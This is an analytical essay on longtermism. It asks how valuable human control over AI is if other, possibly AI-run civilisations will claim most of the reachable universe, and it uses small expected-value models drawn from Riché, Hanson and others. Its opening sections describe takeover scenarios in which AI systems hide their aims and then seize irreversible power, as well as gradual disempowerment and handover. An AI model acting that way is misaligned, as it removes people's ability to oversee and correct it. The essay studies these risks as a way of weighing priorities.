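# The value of human control in a universe filled by AI civilisations

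## The question and the quantities it depends on

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines *strong* longtermism as the view that long-run impact is the most important feature of today's most important decisions. The case for both views depends on how large the future could be. Human civilisation has so far lasted a few thousand years on one planet. If it spreads to other stars and endures, nearly all the lives it ever contains will be lived in the future and away from Earth, and a decision that changes how the expansion goes will matter more than almost any decision with only local effects.

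Many longtermists think the development of advanced artificial intelligence involves decisions of this kind. If AI systems came to direct Earth's civilisation in place of humans, they would also direct what it did with the stars. Arguments for keeping humans in control often rest on the assumption that nobody else will use those stars. The question here is what human control is worth if competing AI-run civilisations will claim most of the universe within Earth's reach, whatever happens on Earth. There are four main answers: that control matters less; that aligning AI matters as much as before, or more; that Earth should claim a share of resources early; and that dealings with the other civilisations matter most. The choice between them depends on a few quantities and on what "AI-run" means.

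### The reachable universe and Earth's share of it

Physics limits how much there is to claim. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies we can now see. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that it can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. Fewer than one in twenty observable galaxies are that close, and the proportion is shrinking. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest neighbouring group of galaxies will be out of reach. These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as in the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that a different model would need a new calculation. They also apply to light. Probes are slower, so the *reachable universe*, meaning the region that probes leaving Earth could ever get to, is smaller.

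A civilisation could reach all these places without sending its people, by launching a probe that builds copies of itself from local material, which then travel on and do the same. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models this kind of spread using only the rate of launches per galaxy, the speed of the probes, and the time when launches first became possible. It finds that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if there had been more than about one launch per million galaxies. Rivals could therefore take nearly everything, given time, even if they were extremely rare.

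An *expanding civilisation* is one that spreads through space and uses what it reaches for its own purposes. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls the visible kind "grabby" and defines them as civilisations that grow at a common speed, change the look of the regions they hold, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. In the paper's simulations, each one grows until it meets a neighbour, which leaves space divided into territories. *Earth's share* is the part of the reachable universe that a civilisation from Earth would end up holding.

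If nothing from Earth ever expanded, other civilisations would in time take over some of the territory that Earth's civilisation would have reached, and the rest would lie unused. The share they would take is the *recovery fraction*. The economist Robin Hanson, lead author of the grabby-aliens paper, made a related point in his essay *What Is At Stake?*. He argued that if others are going to fill the universe, not all of its future value depends on choices on Earth. A reader commenting below the essay asked for the missing number, which is the amount of space that Earth would reach first and others later, compared with the amount that nobody else would ever use.

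### Labour, values and control

People often speak of AI "running" a civilisation without separating who does the work, whose values direct it, and what those values are about. When a family pays a nurse to look after an elderly father, the nurse does the work, the family's values direct it, and those values are about the father's comfort. In today's economy the same person often fills all three roles, because many people work for their own ends and their own welfare.

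*Human control* is the condition in which human values and decisions direct what Earth's civilisation does, even if AI does the work. Once advanced AI can perform every task faster and more cheaply than biological humans, humans will seldom be the efficient choice for any task. Human control does not obviously depend on human labour, because a civilisation in which machines do all the work can still have human purposes. If it did, there would be little hope of keeping it in a competitive world.

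*Alignment*, a related idea, can mean making AI systems pursue what the people they act for want, or making them pursue what is good. An AI that faithfully served a cruel dictator would be aligned in the first sense and badly misaligned in the second. Human control likewise does not guarantee that humans will use it well. How well they will use it is a separate and difficult question, and the value of control depends on the answer.

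### Takeover, handover and delegation

In a takeover, AI systems with aims of their own seize power from people who never meant to give it up. Most discussions of AI risk are about this scenario. Typically, the systems hide their aims for a while, then act abruptly to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse.

Control could pass to AIs without their seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests tolerably well largely because they could not function without people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed people whose labour they could tax. If AI does the work instead, a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens. These pressures also reinforce one another, since companies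 that grow rich by replacing people can spend their wealth on shaping law and public opinion. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and humans might remain prosperous for a long time while gradually losing all say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this.

Some people would give up control on purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes the growing momentum of "AI successionists", who are open to digital beings succeeding humanity. Such an ideology could in principle lead a civilisation to willingly surrender its power to set goals, without any deception by the AI.

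Under delegation, AI makes nearly all the decisions, but on its founders' behalf and in the service of their values. From a distance this would look much like a takeover, since machines would build the probes and manage the economy in both cases. Yet the founders may have lost nothing that matters. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require directing each step. A shepherd with a sheepdog controls the flock without giving orders to individual sheep. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, neither dependence on machines nor delegation for a limited time is permanent disempowerment.

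A good test of whether the founders are still in control is whether they can change the goals they set. Chin and colleagues rightly count the power to reset goals as part of being in control. If the AIs ignored every new instruction, the founders would have lost control even if the AIs still faithfully pursued the original goals. Delegation becomes handover when the founders can no longer revise those goals, and it is easy to imagine nobody noticing when that happens.

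An intermediate case is an AI civilisation that pursues its founders' values for ever but takes no further instructions, perhaps because the founders have died out. Humans no longer control it, by the definition above, yet it might use its resources almost exactly as they would have wished. The worth of control therefore depends on how much value would be lost if humans lost control.

The same applies to other civilisations in the universe. In an *AI-run civilisation*, AI makes the decisions and the founding species no longer directs it. This definition doesn't specify how the AI came to rule or what it cares about. Some alien civilisations may descend from violent takeovers, and others from AI that its makers carefully aligned and then left in charge. So even if AI-run civilisations will fill the universe, they could fill it with something worthwhile.

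### A small model of the stakes

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations interact. The model below is an illustration and forecasts nothing. It uses the notion of *value per unit*, which is how much good a civilisation produces from a given amount of matter and energy, and it has five quantities:

- *s*, Earth's share, in units of resources;
- *h*, the value per unit under human control;
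- *m*, the value per unit under an AI from Earth that has escaped control;
- *a*, the value per unit in other civilisations;
- *r*, the recovery fraction.

The comparison covers only the region that makes up Earth's share. If a civilisation under human control expands into it, the region yields *sh*. If an escaped AI expands into it, the region yields *sm*. If nothing from Earth expands, because humanity dies out or stays at home, other civilisations claim a fraction *r* of the region and produce *sra*, while the rest produces nothing. What happens outside the region is the same in all three cases, so it cancels when one case's value is subtracted from another's.

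The stake in control is therefore *s*(*h* − *m*), the difference between human control and an escaped AI. The stake in expanding is *s*(*h* − *ra*), the difference between human-controlled expansion and no expansion. The difference between an escaped AI and no expansion is *s*(*m* − *ra*), which is negative when *m* is below *ra*. In that case the AI from Earth crowds out neighbours who would have done more good with the same resources.

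We can compare an Earth that is alone with an Earth that has many rivals, in a reachable universe of 100 units with *h* = 1 and *m* = 0.1.

| | Alone (*s* = 100, *r* = 0) | Crowded (*s* = 5, *a* = 0.5, *r* = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Yield under human control | 100 | 5 |
| Yield under an escaped AI | 10 | 0.5 |
| Yield if nothing from Earth expands | 0 | 2.1 |
| Stake in control | 90 | 4.5 |
| Stake in expanding at all | 100 | 2.9 |
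| Escaped AI compared with no expansion | +10 | −1.6 |

The figure of 0.84 for *r* is a best guess from Riché (2025), in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI…*. On the question from Hanson's reader, it implies that for every unit only Earth would ever use, there are about five that others would eventually reach. The other figures are round numbers that make the sums easy.

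Crowding cuts the stake in control twentyfold because it cuts Earth's share twentyfold. It cuts the stake in expanding by a factor of about 34, because others would recover much of what Earth left behind. If Earth is alone, expanding at all is worth slightly more than control, but in the crowded universe control is worth about one and a half times as much as expanding. In general, the stake in control exceeds the stake in expanding exactly when *m* is less than *ra*, which is also the condition for an escaped AI to be worse than no expansion.

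Crowding can make control matter more for one decision and less for another, which explains some of the disagreement. A person choosing between work on preventing human extinction and work on keeping AI under control needs the ratio of the two stakes, and crowding moves that ratio towards control. For someone choosing between either of these and helping people alive today, the absolute size of the stakes matters, and crowding has reduced it enormously.

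The results are sensitive to the values per unit, which astronomy cannot determine. If other civilisations are no better than Earth's escaped AI, so that *a* is also 0.1, the stake in expanding rises to 4.58, slightly above the stake in control, and an escaped AI is again slightly better than nothing. If instead the escaped AI shares most human values, so that *m* is 0.9, the stake in control falls to 0.5 in the crowded universe and 10 in the empty one.

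Riché's model is the most similar published model to this one. It also has three outcomes: an aligned civilisation from Earth, a misaligned one, and none. But it sets the value of the misaligned civilisation at zero and compares other civilisations with the average of Earth's possible outcomes, good and bad, which gives them higher ratings than a comparison with human control would. If Earth had an even chance of a good outcome, a rating of 0.9 on Riché's scale would be only 0.45 on a scale where human control counts as 1.

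The model's simplifications also matter. It gives the same *s* to humans and to an escaped AI, although one of them might expand faster or defend its territory better. It also ignores any effect that Earth has on value produced elsewhere. Hanson's essay says we can affect our descendants' lives over roughly the next billion years, before they meet anyone else, and their influence on the mix of cultures after that. The model covers only territory, so it leaves out that later influence.

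### Absolute difference and fraction of the whole

The fate of Earth's civilisation can matter even if it will produce only a small fraction of all the value in the universe. In the crowded case above, other civilisations hold 95 units and produce 47.5, so Earth under human control accounts for 5 out of 52.5, or about 9.5 per cent. Suppose another 900 units lie far beyond Earth's reach, held by civilisations that produce 0.5 per unit. Earth's fraction falls to about 1 per cent, but the stake in control is still 4.5, because who governs Earth doesn't affect what the distant civilisations produce.

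The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. We compare two acts by subtracting one expected value from the other, so any value that neither act can change cancels out. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore focuses on the difference that life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Crowding by other civilisations lowers the stakes because it reduces what Earth can reach and because those civilisations use what Earth leaves. A large amount of value elsewhere does not by itself lower the stakes.

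Someone who thinks an empty universe and a crowded one are equally likely would put the expected stake in control at 47.25 units, 45 of which come from the possibility that Earth is alone. So if only what happens to Earth's own share counts, a person who is unsure whether aliens exist should act largely as though they don't.

All of this assumes that value adds up across the universe, which some ethical theories deny. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone in them, and bounded theories hold that further good counts for less and less as the total nears a ceiling. On such theories, the background population that our choices cannot affect matters in principle, but Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that it tends to make less practical difference than one would expect. When that population is large enough, a wide range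 of these theories converge with some additive theory in what they recommend. Average utilitarianism converges with a theory on which a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds a certain critical level. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the intuition for bounded theories. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, and in a universe full of other civilisations Earth can change the total only slightly. The curve may be nearly flat at that point, which would shrink all the stakes, but in about the same proportion, so their order would stay the same.

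## The view that human control matters less

If other civilisations will take most of the universe anyway, who governs Earth may matter much less. Hanson argues for a version of this view in *What Is At Stake?* by comparing two pictures of history. In the traditional Christian picture, God decides the overall course of events, and people choose between good and evil only in their own lives and among those near them. In the picture he attributes to today's elites, all the universe's future value depends on the present generations, who could lose it through a bad decision about AI or the climate. Hanson thinks the second picture is wrong and that people can "relax a bit".

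Hanson argues that expanding civilisations will control all of space within about a billion years. His evidence is that humans appeared very early in a universe whose longest-lived stars will shine for trillions of years. No new species can arise in territory that others already use, so a species like ours had to appear before space filled up. Hanson expects our descendants to meet hundreds of other civilisations or more, full of creatures who find their lives worth living, so the survival of value will not depend on humans. After contact, humans could still influence how far others adopt human attitudes and whether they are better off for it. Hanson therefore thinks we should try to become "worthy of emulating" about as hard as we try to avoid extinction.

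The philosopher Peter Singer holds that suffering and happiness matter equally whichever species they belong to, and many longtermists would extend the same concern to aliens. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped longtermism, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end the human future. But if aliens would settle the places that humans left empty, and their lives count as much as ours, extinction destroys far less than Parfit supposed. Most of what humanity gained by expanding would come at the expense of another civilisation that would have used the same stars.

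If this is right, longtermists should also accept larger gambles. In an otherwise empty universe, extinction would lose so much value that it is usually worth giving up some possible gains for safety. If neighbouring AI civilisations would take over after humanity's extinction, less value is lost when a gamble fails, so a technology that might either destroy humanity or make it flourish, such as advanced AI, becomes more attractive.

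Even if aliens took every other star, the present generation would not necessarily take priority over future ones. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, stayed on Earth for the next billion years, about 10^17 people would live, ten million times as many as are alive now. Human extinction would prevent most of those lives unless aliens reached Earth much sooner than Hanson expects.

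### Share, duration and replacement

People who think human control matters less tend not to distinguish between three claims: that Earth's share of resources will be small, that human control will not last past contact with other civilisations, and that those civilisations would use the resources just as well. These claims concern different quantities, and someone could accept any one and reject the others.

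If Earth's share is small, every stake that depends on its territory is smaller too, but the territory could still be large by ordinary standards. *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of galaxies we could affect at about 20 billion, so a 5 per cent share would contain a billion.

If a region produced value evenly for a trillion years and human control ended at contact with another civilisation after the first billion, humans would have controlled the production of only a thousandth of that value. Whether contact would end human control depends on how civilisations compete and whether those who reach resources first can defend them. Even if every civilisation lost sole control of its region at contact, the loss might be smaller than it looks, because each would gain some influence over the others.

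Suppose that 200 civilisations of equal size meet and blend their values, and every region then produces the average of what the 200 would have produced separately. If Earth's civilisation is guided by human values that produce 1 unit of value per unit of resources, rather than by an escaped AI that would produce 0.1, the average rises by 0.9 divided by 200. That rise applies to all 200 regions, so the total gain is 0.9 times the resources of one region. The gain would have been the same if Earth's civilisation had kept sole control of its own region. This result depends on giving each civilisation equal weight. Humans might have less influence than their territory suggests if blending favours the values that spread fastest, or more if other civilisations copy what they admire, as Hanson hopes.

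The claim that others would do as well could mean that aliens would use Earth's share of the universe as well as humans would. On that reading, it matters less whether humans expand, but it matters just as much whether they control AI, because an escaped AI would occupy the region itself. The argument from Singer and Parfit therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for preventing a takeover.

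The argument can be extended, however, and the extended version is the most serious case for the view. If the other civilisations are run by AI, anyone who thinks they would use their resources as well as humans needs a reason to expect worse from Earth's own AI. Without one, the value per unit of resources should be about as high under an escaped AI as under human control, so it matters little which of them controls the region.

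However, the founders of some other civilisations may have aligned their AIs, so other civilisations may yield more on average than an AI that escaped human control on Earth. If half of the other civilisations yield 0.9 per unit because their founders aligned the AI well, and half yield 0.1 because their AI escaped, the average is 0.5, but Earth's escaped AI would still yield about 0.1.

There is little evidence about how good other civilisations would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider several possible successors to humanity, including extraterrestrials, uncontrolled AI and a civilisation descended from another animal on Earth. They think space settlement by these successors may be worse in expectation than settlement by humans or their descendants. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* notes that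 how the output of different civilisations would compare has hardly been studied. This lack of evidence might justify treating humans as average, but it gives little reason to be confident that nothing would be lost without human control.

### From a small share to a small stake

Suppose Earth will hold 5 per cent of the reachable universe. If value is linear in resources, so that twice the resources produce twice the value, Earth's share accounts for 5 per cent of the value at stake. Many people find the consequences of this linear view hard to accept. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice between a guaranteed good society confined to the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On the linear view, the gamble is vastly better because the near-best future would use billions of galaxies.

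One way to avoid this is to adopt a bounded theory, on which value saturates as it nears a ceiling. The result then depends heavily on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose first that it applies only to what Earth's civilisation produces, and that value is 1 − exp(−*x*/0.02), where *x* is the fraction of the reachable universe that Earth's civilisation puts to the best use. With the whole universe, the value is almost exactly 1. With 5 per cent, it is 0.918, so losing 95 per cent of the territory would reduce the value by only about 8 per cent.

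The effect on how much is at stake in human control can be even stranger. Under this formula, an escaped AI that produces a tenth as much good per unit is equivalent to a civilisation that puts a tenth of the territory to the best use.

| How value scales | Earth's share | Human control | Escaped AI | Stake in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear | 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
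| Saturates within Earth's share | 100% | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Saturates within Earth's share | 5% | 0.918 | 0.221 | 0.697 |

A small share of the universe does not imply a small stake in human control. If the whole universe is available, even a wasteful AI produces enough good to come close to the upper limit on value, so human control adds almost nothing. If only 5 per cent is available, the AI falls far short of that limit, and the stake in control is about a hundred times larger. If the escaped AI produced nothing of value, cutting the share from the whole universe to 5 per cent would reduce the stake only from 1 to 0.918.

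There are good reasons to doubt this kind of view. Forethought compares it to caring about what happens inside one bubble rising from the ocean floor, however many other bubbles there are. It can also favour an option even when an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some. The escaped AI's high score also depends on subtracting bad things from good ones before applying the curve. *No Easy Eutopia* finds that if the curve is applied to goods and bads separately, a future can lose more than half its potential value when as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes towards bad things. A vast civilisation that was good on balance could therefore still score poorly.

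A ceiling on the total good in the universe supports the view much better. The formula is the same, but *x* now includes what everyone produces. If other civilisations hold 95 per cent of the reachable universe and use it half as well as possible, they raise *x* to 0.475, which already brings the total value close to the maximum. A human-controlled civilisation with the remaining 5 per cent would then add only about one 22-billionth of the maximum. But if the others produced nothing of value, it would add 0.918 of the maximum, as in the local case.

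The same flattening applies to the good we could do by helping people today, so it does not by itself favour them. It does matter to someone who also cares about things outside the total, such as keeping promises or respecting rights, as Carl Shulman discusses in *Population ethics and inaccessible populations* (2014). Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's parliamentary model of moral uncertainty treats moral theories as parties that bargain over what to do. Before learning whether the universe was crowded, a party that believed in a ceiling might have agreed to give way in crowded worlds if it could decide in nearly empty ones, where it thought much more was at stake. Under such a bargain, discovering other good civilisations would be a reason to give more weight to other duties.

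### Average welfare in a crowded universe

Average utilitarianism might seem to make humanity's future less important than linear views do, because the average does not grow with the size of the population. Suppose ten billion people exist, each with a welfare of 1. An average utilitarian would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5.

A large population elsewhere changes this. If *p* people exist whom we cannot affect, and we add *n* people whose welfare exceeds theirs by *w*, the average rises by *wn*/(*n* + *p*). When *p* is much larger than *n*, that is nearly *wn*/*p*, so doubling the number of new people roughly doubles the improvement. Average utilitarianism therefore converges with a critical-level theory that values each new life by how far its welfare exceeds the background average. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable value views, on which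 extra people add less and less value as the population grows.

Tarsney and Thomas also work out what this implies for existential catastrophe. They suppose that the present generation has ten billion people with a welfare of 1, that 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will follow if no catastrophe occurs, and that the chance of catastrophe is one half. They then ask how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce that chance slightly. With no background population, the answer is about 2 units of welfare per unit of probability. With a background of 10^13 others whose average welfare is zero, it is about 4,000, and with 10^20 it is about 20 million. At that rate, reducing the risk by one in a billion would justify giving up 2 per cent of the present generation's welfare. A background of 10^20 is equivalent to a thousand alien civilisations, each with the 10^17 people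 that ours could have. For an average utilitarian, then, a crowded universe can make the long-term future far more important relative to the present.

But whether human control raises or lowers average welfare depends on how well the aliens live. If their average welfare were 1.9 instead of zero, each future human at 2 would count for a twentieth as much. If it were 3, those humans would lower the average, and an average utilitarian would prefer an escaped AI that filled Earth's share with machines that feel nothing. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare in advanced civilisations could be very high, very low or anything in between, so it is unclear whether average utilitarians should favour human control.

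Many philosophers regard this dependence on distant lives as a reason to reject such theories. Nick Beckstead imagines world leaders who decide to build an asteroid defence system for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from a large and happy population in a now unreachable part of the universe, and the leaders conclude that the system matters much less. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, press a similar objection against a related theory that sums the averages of successive generations, because it still lets the value of a new life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant. An average utilitarian could respond by counting only people whom our actions might affect, but Tarsney and Thomas point out that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better.

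Shulman raises a different problem for anyone who neglects their own planet because it is a tiny part of the universe. If people elsewhere reason the same way, their combined neglect might lower the value of the whole universe by, say, 10 per cent. Whether one person should count that loss depends on whether choices matter only for what they cause, or also for what they indicate about others who think alike.

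### Variety and scarcity

Some people think that a universe with many kinds of good life is better than one that repeats the best kind. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) turns this idea into a theory. All possible experiences can be pictured as points on a colour wheel, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, and each further near-copy adds less light. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar measure for bad experiences.

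On this theory, the number of other civilisations matters less than how much their experiences resemble ours. Aliens with very different experiences would add other kinds of experience to the universe and leave the value of human lives unchanged. If AI-run civilisations mostly filled space with copies of a few efficient minds, most kinds of experience would still be missing, however much territory those civilisations held. An escaped AI from Earth that did the same would add little, so human control could still matter a great deal.

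The case for human control is weaker if the universe is infinite. Other civilisations may then have fully lit every part of the wheel, and on the simplest version of the theory nothing we did could add value. *The Saturation View* leans towards a version that uses hyperreal numbers, which include quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. On this version, each addition has infinitesimal value, which would be enough to decide between two otherwise equal acts but hardly enough to outweigh any other moral concern.

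A human-directed civilisation might also be valuable because it was rare. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, gives the example of a broken antique statue, which is worth more if few others like it survive. He applies the same reasoning to intelligent life, which would have extra value if it existed only on Earth. If AI ran nearly every other civilisation, human direction might be almost unique even though intelligent life was common.

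Rarity adds value only to something that is already worth having. An escaped AI devoted to making some peculiar object would also be unique, but nobody would want it to have a billion galaxies for that reason. Human-directed star systems would also become less rare as their number grew, so rarity is a reason to preserve some human-directed civilisation but adds little to the case for human control of everything Earth could reach. And if an AI that no longer took instructions produced the same lives that humans would have chosen, it is unclear what value the rarity of human direction would add.

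### Losing significance without losing value

The view appeals partly because people feel that a crowded universe would make us unimportant. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anybody out there* (2016) expresses this feeling by calling human extinction in such a universe "no more than a sad footnote". Kahane agrees that other civilisations would make us less significant, but his account of significance shows why it is a poor guide to what we should do.

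For Kahane, something is significant if it has or brings about enough value to deserve attention, given everything else in view. A tragedy that fills pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and nothing in a history of England. The tragedy is equally bad in all three cases, just as a person's pain is equally bad in a small universe and a vast one. The size of the universe does not make humanity insignificant, because empty space takes no attention away from us. Other valuable beings would, and Kahane thinks that if there are very many of them, our significance would be "massively diluted".

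Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* holds that importance depends on the difference something makes to value, and rejects a rival account on which importance requires a large causal effect on the relevant scale. If Kahane is right, a civilisation that holds only a small part of the universe could still be important.

Kahane also writes in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that in a crowded universe it would make little difference whether humanity continued to exist. The difference would be small as a fraction of everything there is, but it doesn't follow that it would be small in absolute terms. Rescuing a drowning child is worth no less now, with some eight billion people on Earth, than it was when the population was half as large. When we compare two acts, the value that would exist either way cancels out, however much of it there is.

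Significance matters when attention is scarce. A doctor in a crowded ward may have to leave one patient to treat another in greater pain. But we cannot help most of the civilisations that would make us less significant, and the importance of those we cannot help gives us no reason to put less effort into Earth's future.

### How far the view should change priorities

If value is linear, the stake in human control is twenty times smaller in a crowded universe than in an empty one. This would change a choice to work on control rather than help people alive today only if that work would have been less than twenty times as valuable as the help in an empty universe. For someone who thinks the two universes equally likely, the expected stake is still more than half of what it would be if Earth were alone, so the choice would change only if work on control would have been less than about 1.9 times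 as valuable as the help in an empty universe.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to stop treating the whole reachable universe as what is at stake in keeping control of Earth. To conclude that control matters little, one must also be nearly certain that rivals exist and make a further assumption. This could be that the total good in the universe approaches a limit and other civilisations will supply most of it, or that an AI which escaped from Earth would use its resources about as well as humans would. The second assumption depends on what such an AI would value and whether its preferences count as much as ours. We can learn almost nothing about either from the number of alien civilisations.

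## The view that alignment keeps or gains importance

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, accepts much of Hanson's picture, in which many civilisations will divide the universe, but still thinks a great deal depends on how humans build AI. In an essay written with Rob Bensinger, he guesses that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away. He also doubts that any civilisation's head start in years is greater than its distance from us in light years, so one that evolved a billion years before humans is probably more than a billion light years away. If so, a sphere of stars roughly 250 million light years in radius will go to whatever spreads from Earth. Soares and Bensinger think an aligned AI, meaning one that did what humans would ideally want, would help people fill that sphere with things worth having. They expect a misaligned AI to fill it with something pointless.

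The sphere's radius is one sixty-sixth of the 16.5 billion light years that Ord gives as the limit for light, so it contains about one part in 290,000 of the volume of the reachable universe. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on an online forum, the philosopher Will MacAskill puts the number of stars we could affect at about 10^22. If stars are spread evenly, about 35 million billion of them lie inside the sphere. On a linear view of value, crowding on this scale reduces the stake in Earth's AI far more than a 5 per cent share does, which reduces it twentyfold. The remaining stake would still be far larger than anything that could happen on Earth alone.

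Soares and Bensinger also argue that any meeting with aliens is probably hundreds of millions of years away, which leaves plenty of time to prepare, whereas humans may build superintelligent AI very soon. They also doubt that humans could keep the region by refusing to build such AI. If humans did refuse, Soares gives them a 20 per cent chance of keeping it, with a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens overpower them and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. He calls these numbers off-the-cuff, and they depend on the assumption that a less intelligent civilisation could not defend its territory. But if they are even roughly right, human control probably cannot last in a crowded universe unless humans have powerful, aligned AI. Alignment would then matter more for keeping control than it would if Earth were alone.

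### Why neighbours can replace us but cannot undo a takeover

None of this settles whether aligning AI matters more than preventing human extinction by other means. Riché argues that a crowded universe favours alignment, based on two hypotheses. The first is that other civilisations will claim most of the resources Earth could have had, whether or not anything from Earth expands. The second is that they would do about as much good with each unit of resources as an expanding civilisation from Earth would on average.

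Extinction would leave the region open to these neighbours, but an expanding misaligned AI would keep them out. So if both hypotheses are true, the presence of neighbours removes much of the value of preventing extinction without reducing the value of preventing misalignment.

This contrast works only if "extinction" means the end of all intelligent life from Earth. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill insists on distinguishing this from human extinction, because an AI that killed every human and went on to build its own civilisation would not have ended intelligent life from Earth. Most work on AI safety therefore belongs on the alignment side of the comparison, even though people often describe it as preventing extinction. He adds that the likely presence of other civilisations has for some time been one of his reasons to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction.

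### Riché's model

Riché's model assigns a value of 1 if an aligned civilisation from Earth expands, 0 if a misaligned one does, and *C* if nothing from Earth expands, where *C* is the value other civilisations produce. Here, "aligned" means that the civilisation's AI pursues good values and stays open to correction, which requires more than obeying its owners.

Let *S* be the chance that a civilisation from Earth expands, and *A* the chance that it is aligned, given that it expands. The expected value is then:

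*U* = *S* × *A* × 1 + *S* × (1 − *A*) × 0 + (1 − *S*) × *C*

The middle term is zero, so *U* = *SA* + (1 − *S*)*C*. In the notation of the small model above, *h* is 1, *m* is 0 and *C* is *ra*, the recovery fraction multiplied by the neighbours' value per unit.

To find *C*, Riché estimates how much of the value expected from an expanding Earth would survive if Earth never expanded. Riché multiplies 0.84, the best guess for the recovery fraction, by 0.90, a guess at the good that neighbours do per unit, relative to Earth's average. The product is 0.756, which Riché rounds down to 0.75. An expanding Earth yields *A* on average, so *C* is 0.75 × *A*. Riché then holds *C* constant, because better alignment on Earth does not improve what its neighbours do.

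The figure of 0.84 depends on evidential decision theory, which counts both an act's effects and what the act indicates about others who reason alike. Riché concedes that the first hypothesis may be quite wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only effects. MacAskill suggested that neighbours could cut the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed, unless intelligent life turns out to be much more common than current best guesses imply.

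### A hundred Earths

Riché's optimistic scenario assumes a 50 per cent chance of alignment, that an aligned civilisation always expands, and that a misaligned AI expands half the time. Out of a hundred Earths, 50 would produce an aligned civilisation that expands and 25 a misaligned AI that expands. On the other 25, alignment fails and nothing expands, perhaps because the AI destroys humanity and then breaks down.

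So 75 Earths in a hundred expand, and *S* is 0.75. Of those 75, 50 are aligned, so *A* is 0.67. *C* is the product of the two, 0.5. Across the hundred regions, the aligned civilisations yield 50, the misaligned ones yield nothing, and neighbours who move into the 25 empty regions yield 12.5. The average per region is 0.625.

We can compare three ways of changing a single Earth's fate. If an Earth that would have stayed empty expands instead, with the usual odds of alignment, its region yields 0.67 on average. Neighbours would have produced 0.5 there, so the gain is 0.17. If an expanding AI is aligned rather than misaligned, its region yields 1 instead of nothing. If a misaligned AI stays at home rather than expanding, neighbours produce 0.5 in a region it would have wasted.

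The gain from survival is *A* − *C*, the gain from alignment is 1, and the gain from containment (keeping a misaligned AI at home) is *C*. (Strictly, *U* rises by *S* for each unit of *A*, but Riché divides by *S* so that every comparison involves moving the same amount of probability.) These results match Riché's unadjusted table, which gives 0.17, 1.00 and 0.50. A fourth row gives 0.58 for splitting effort equally between alignment and survival, as Riché thinks AI-safety work does at present.

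Alignment's lead over survival and containment is much larger in Riché's pessimistic scenario, where the chance of alignment is only 1 per cent. Moving one Earth from misaligned to aligned expansion is still worth 1, but survival is worth only 0.005 and containment 0.015, because an expanding Earth would almost always turn out badly and neighbouring civilisations no better than Earth's average would do little good either.

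A gap of two hundred to one between alignment and survival would be misleading, because alignment may be very hard to achieve when its chances are so low. Riché therefore assumes that a given effort shifts the odds by a constant factor. Doubling the odds would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but a probability of 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent. In practice, this means multiplying each value by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability being raised.

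With this adjustment, alignment in the pessimistic scenario is worth 0.019 and survival 0.001, so the ratio between them falls from about 200 to about 16 (calculated from unrounded values). The adjustment changes little in the optimistic scenario, where alignment is worth 0.22, containment 0.12 and survival 0.03. The three rank in the same order in both scenarios, with or without the adjustment.

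The adjusted figures contain a small inconsistency, because Riché applies both changes to all 100 Earths. Making misaligned AIs more likely to stay at home affects only the 50 Earths where alignment fails, and raising *A* affects only the 75 that expand. If each change is scaled by the number of Earths it affects, containment in the optimistic scenario is worth about 38 per cent as much as alignment, rather than the 56 per cent Riché reports. The relative value of survival rises from 14 per cent to 19. The ranking stays the same, but the case for working on containment is weaker.

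### Good and poor neighbours

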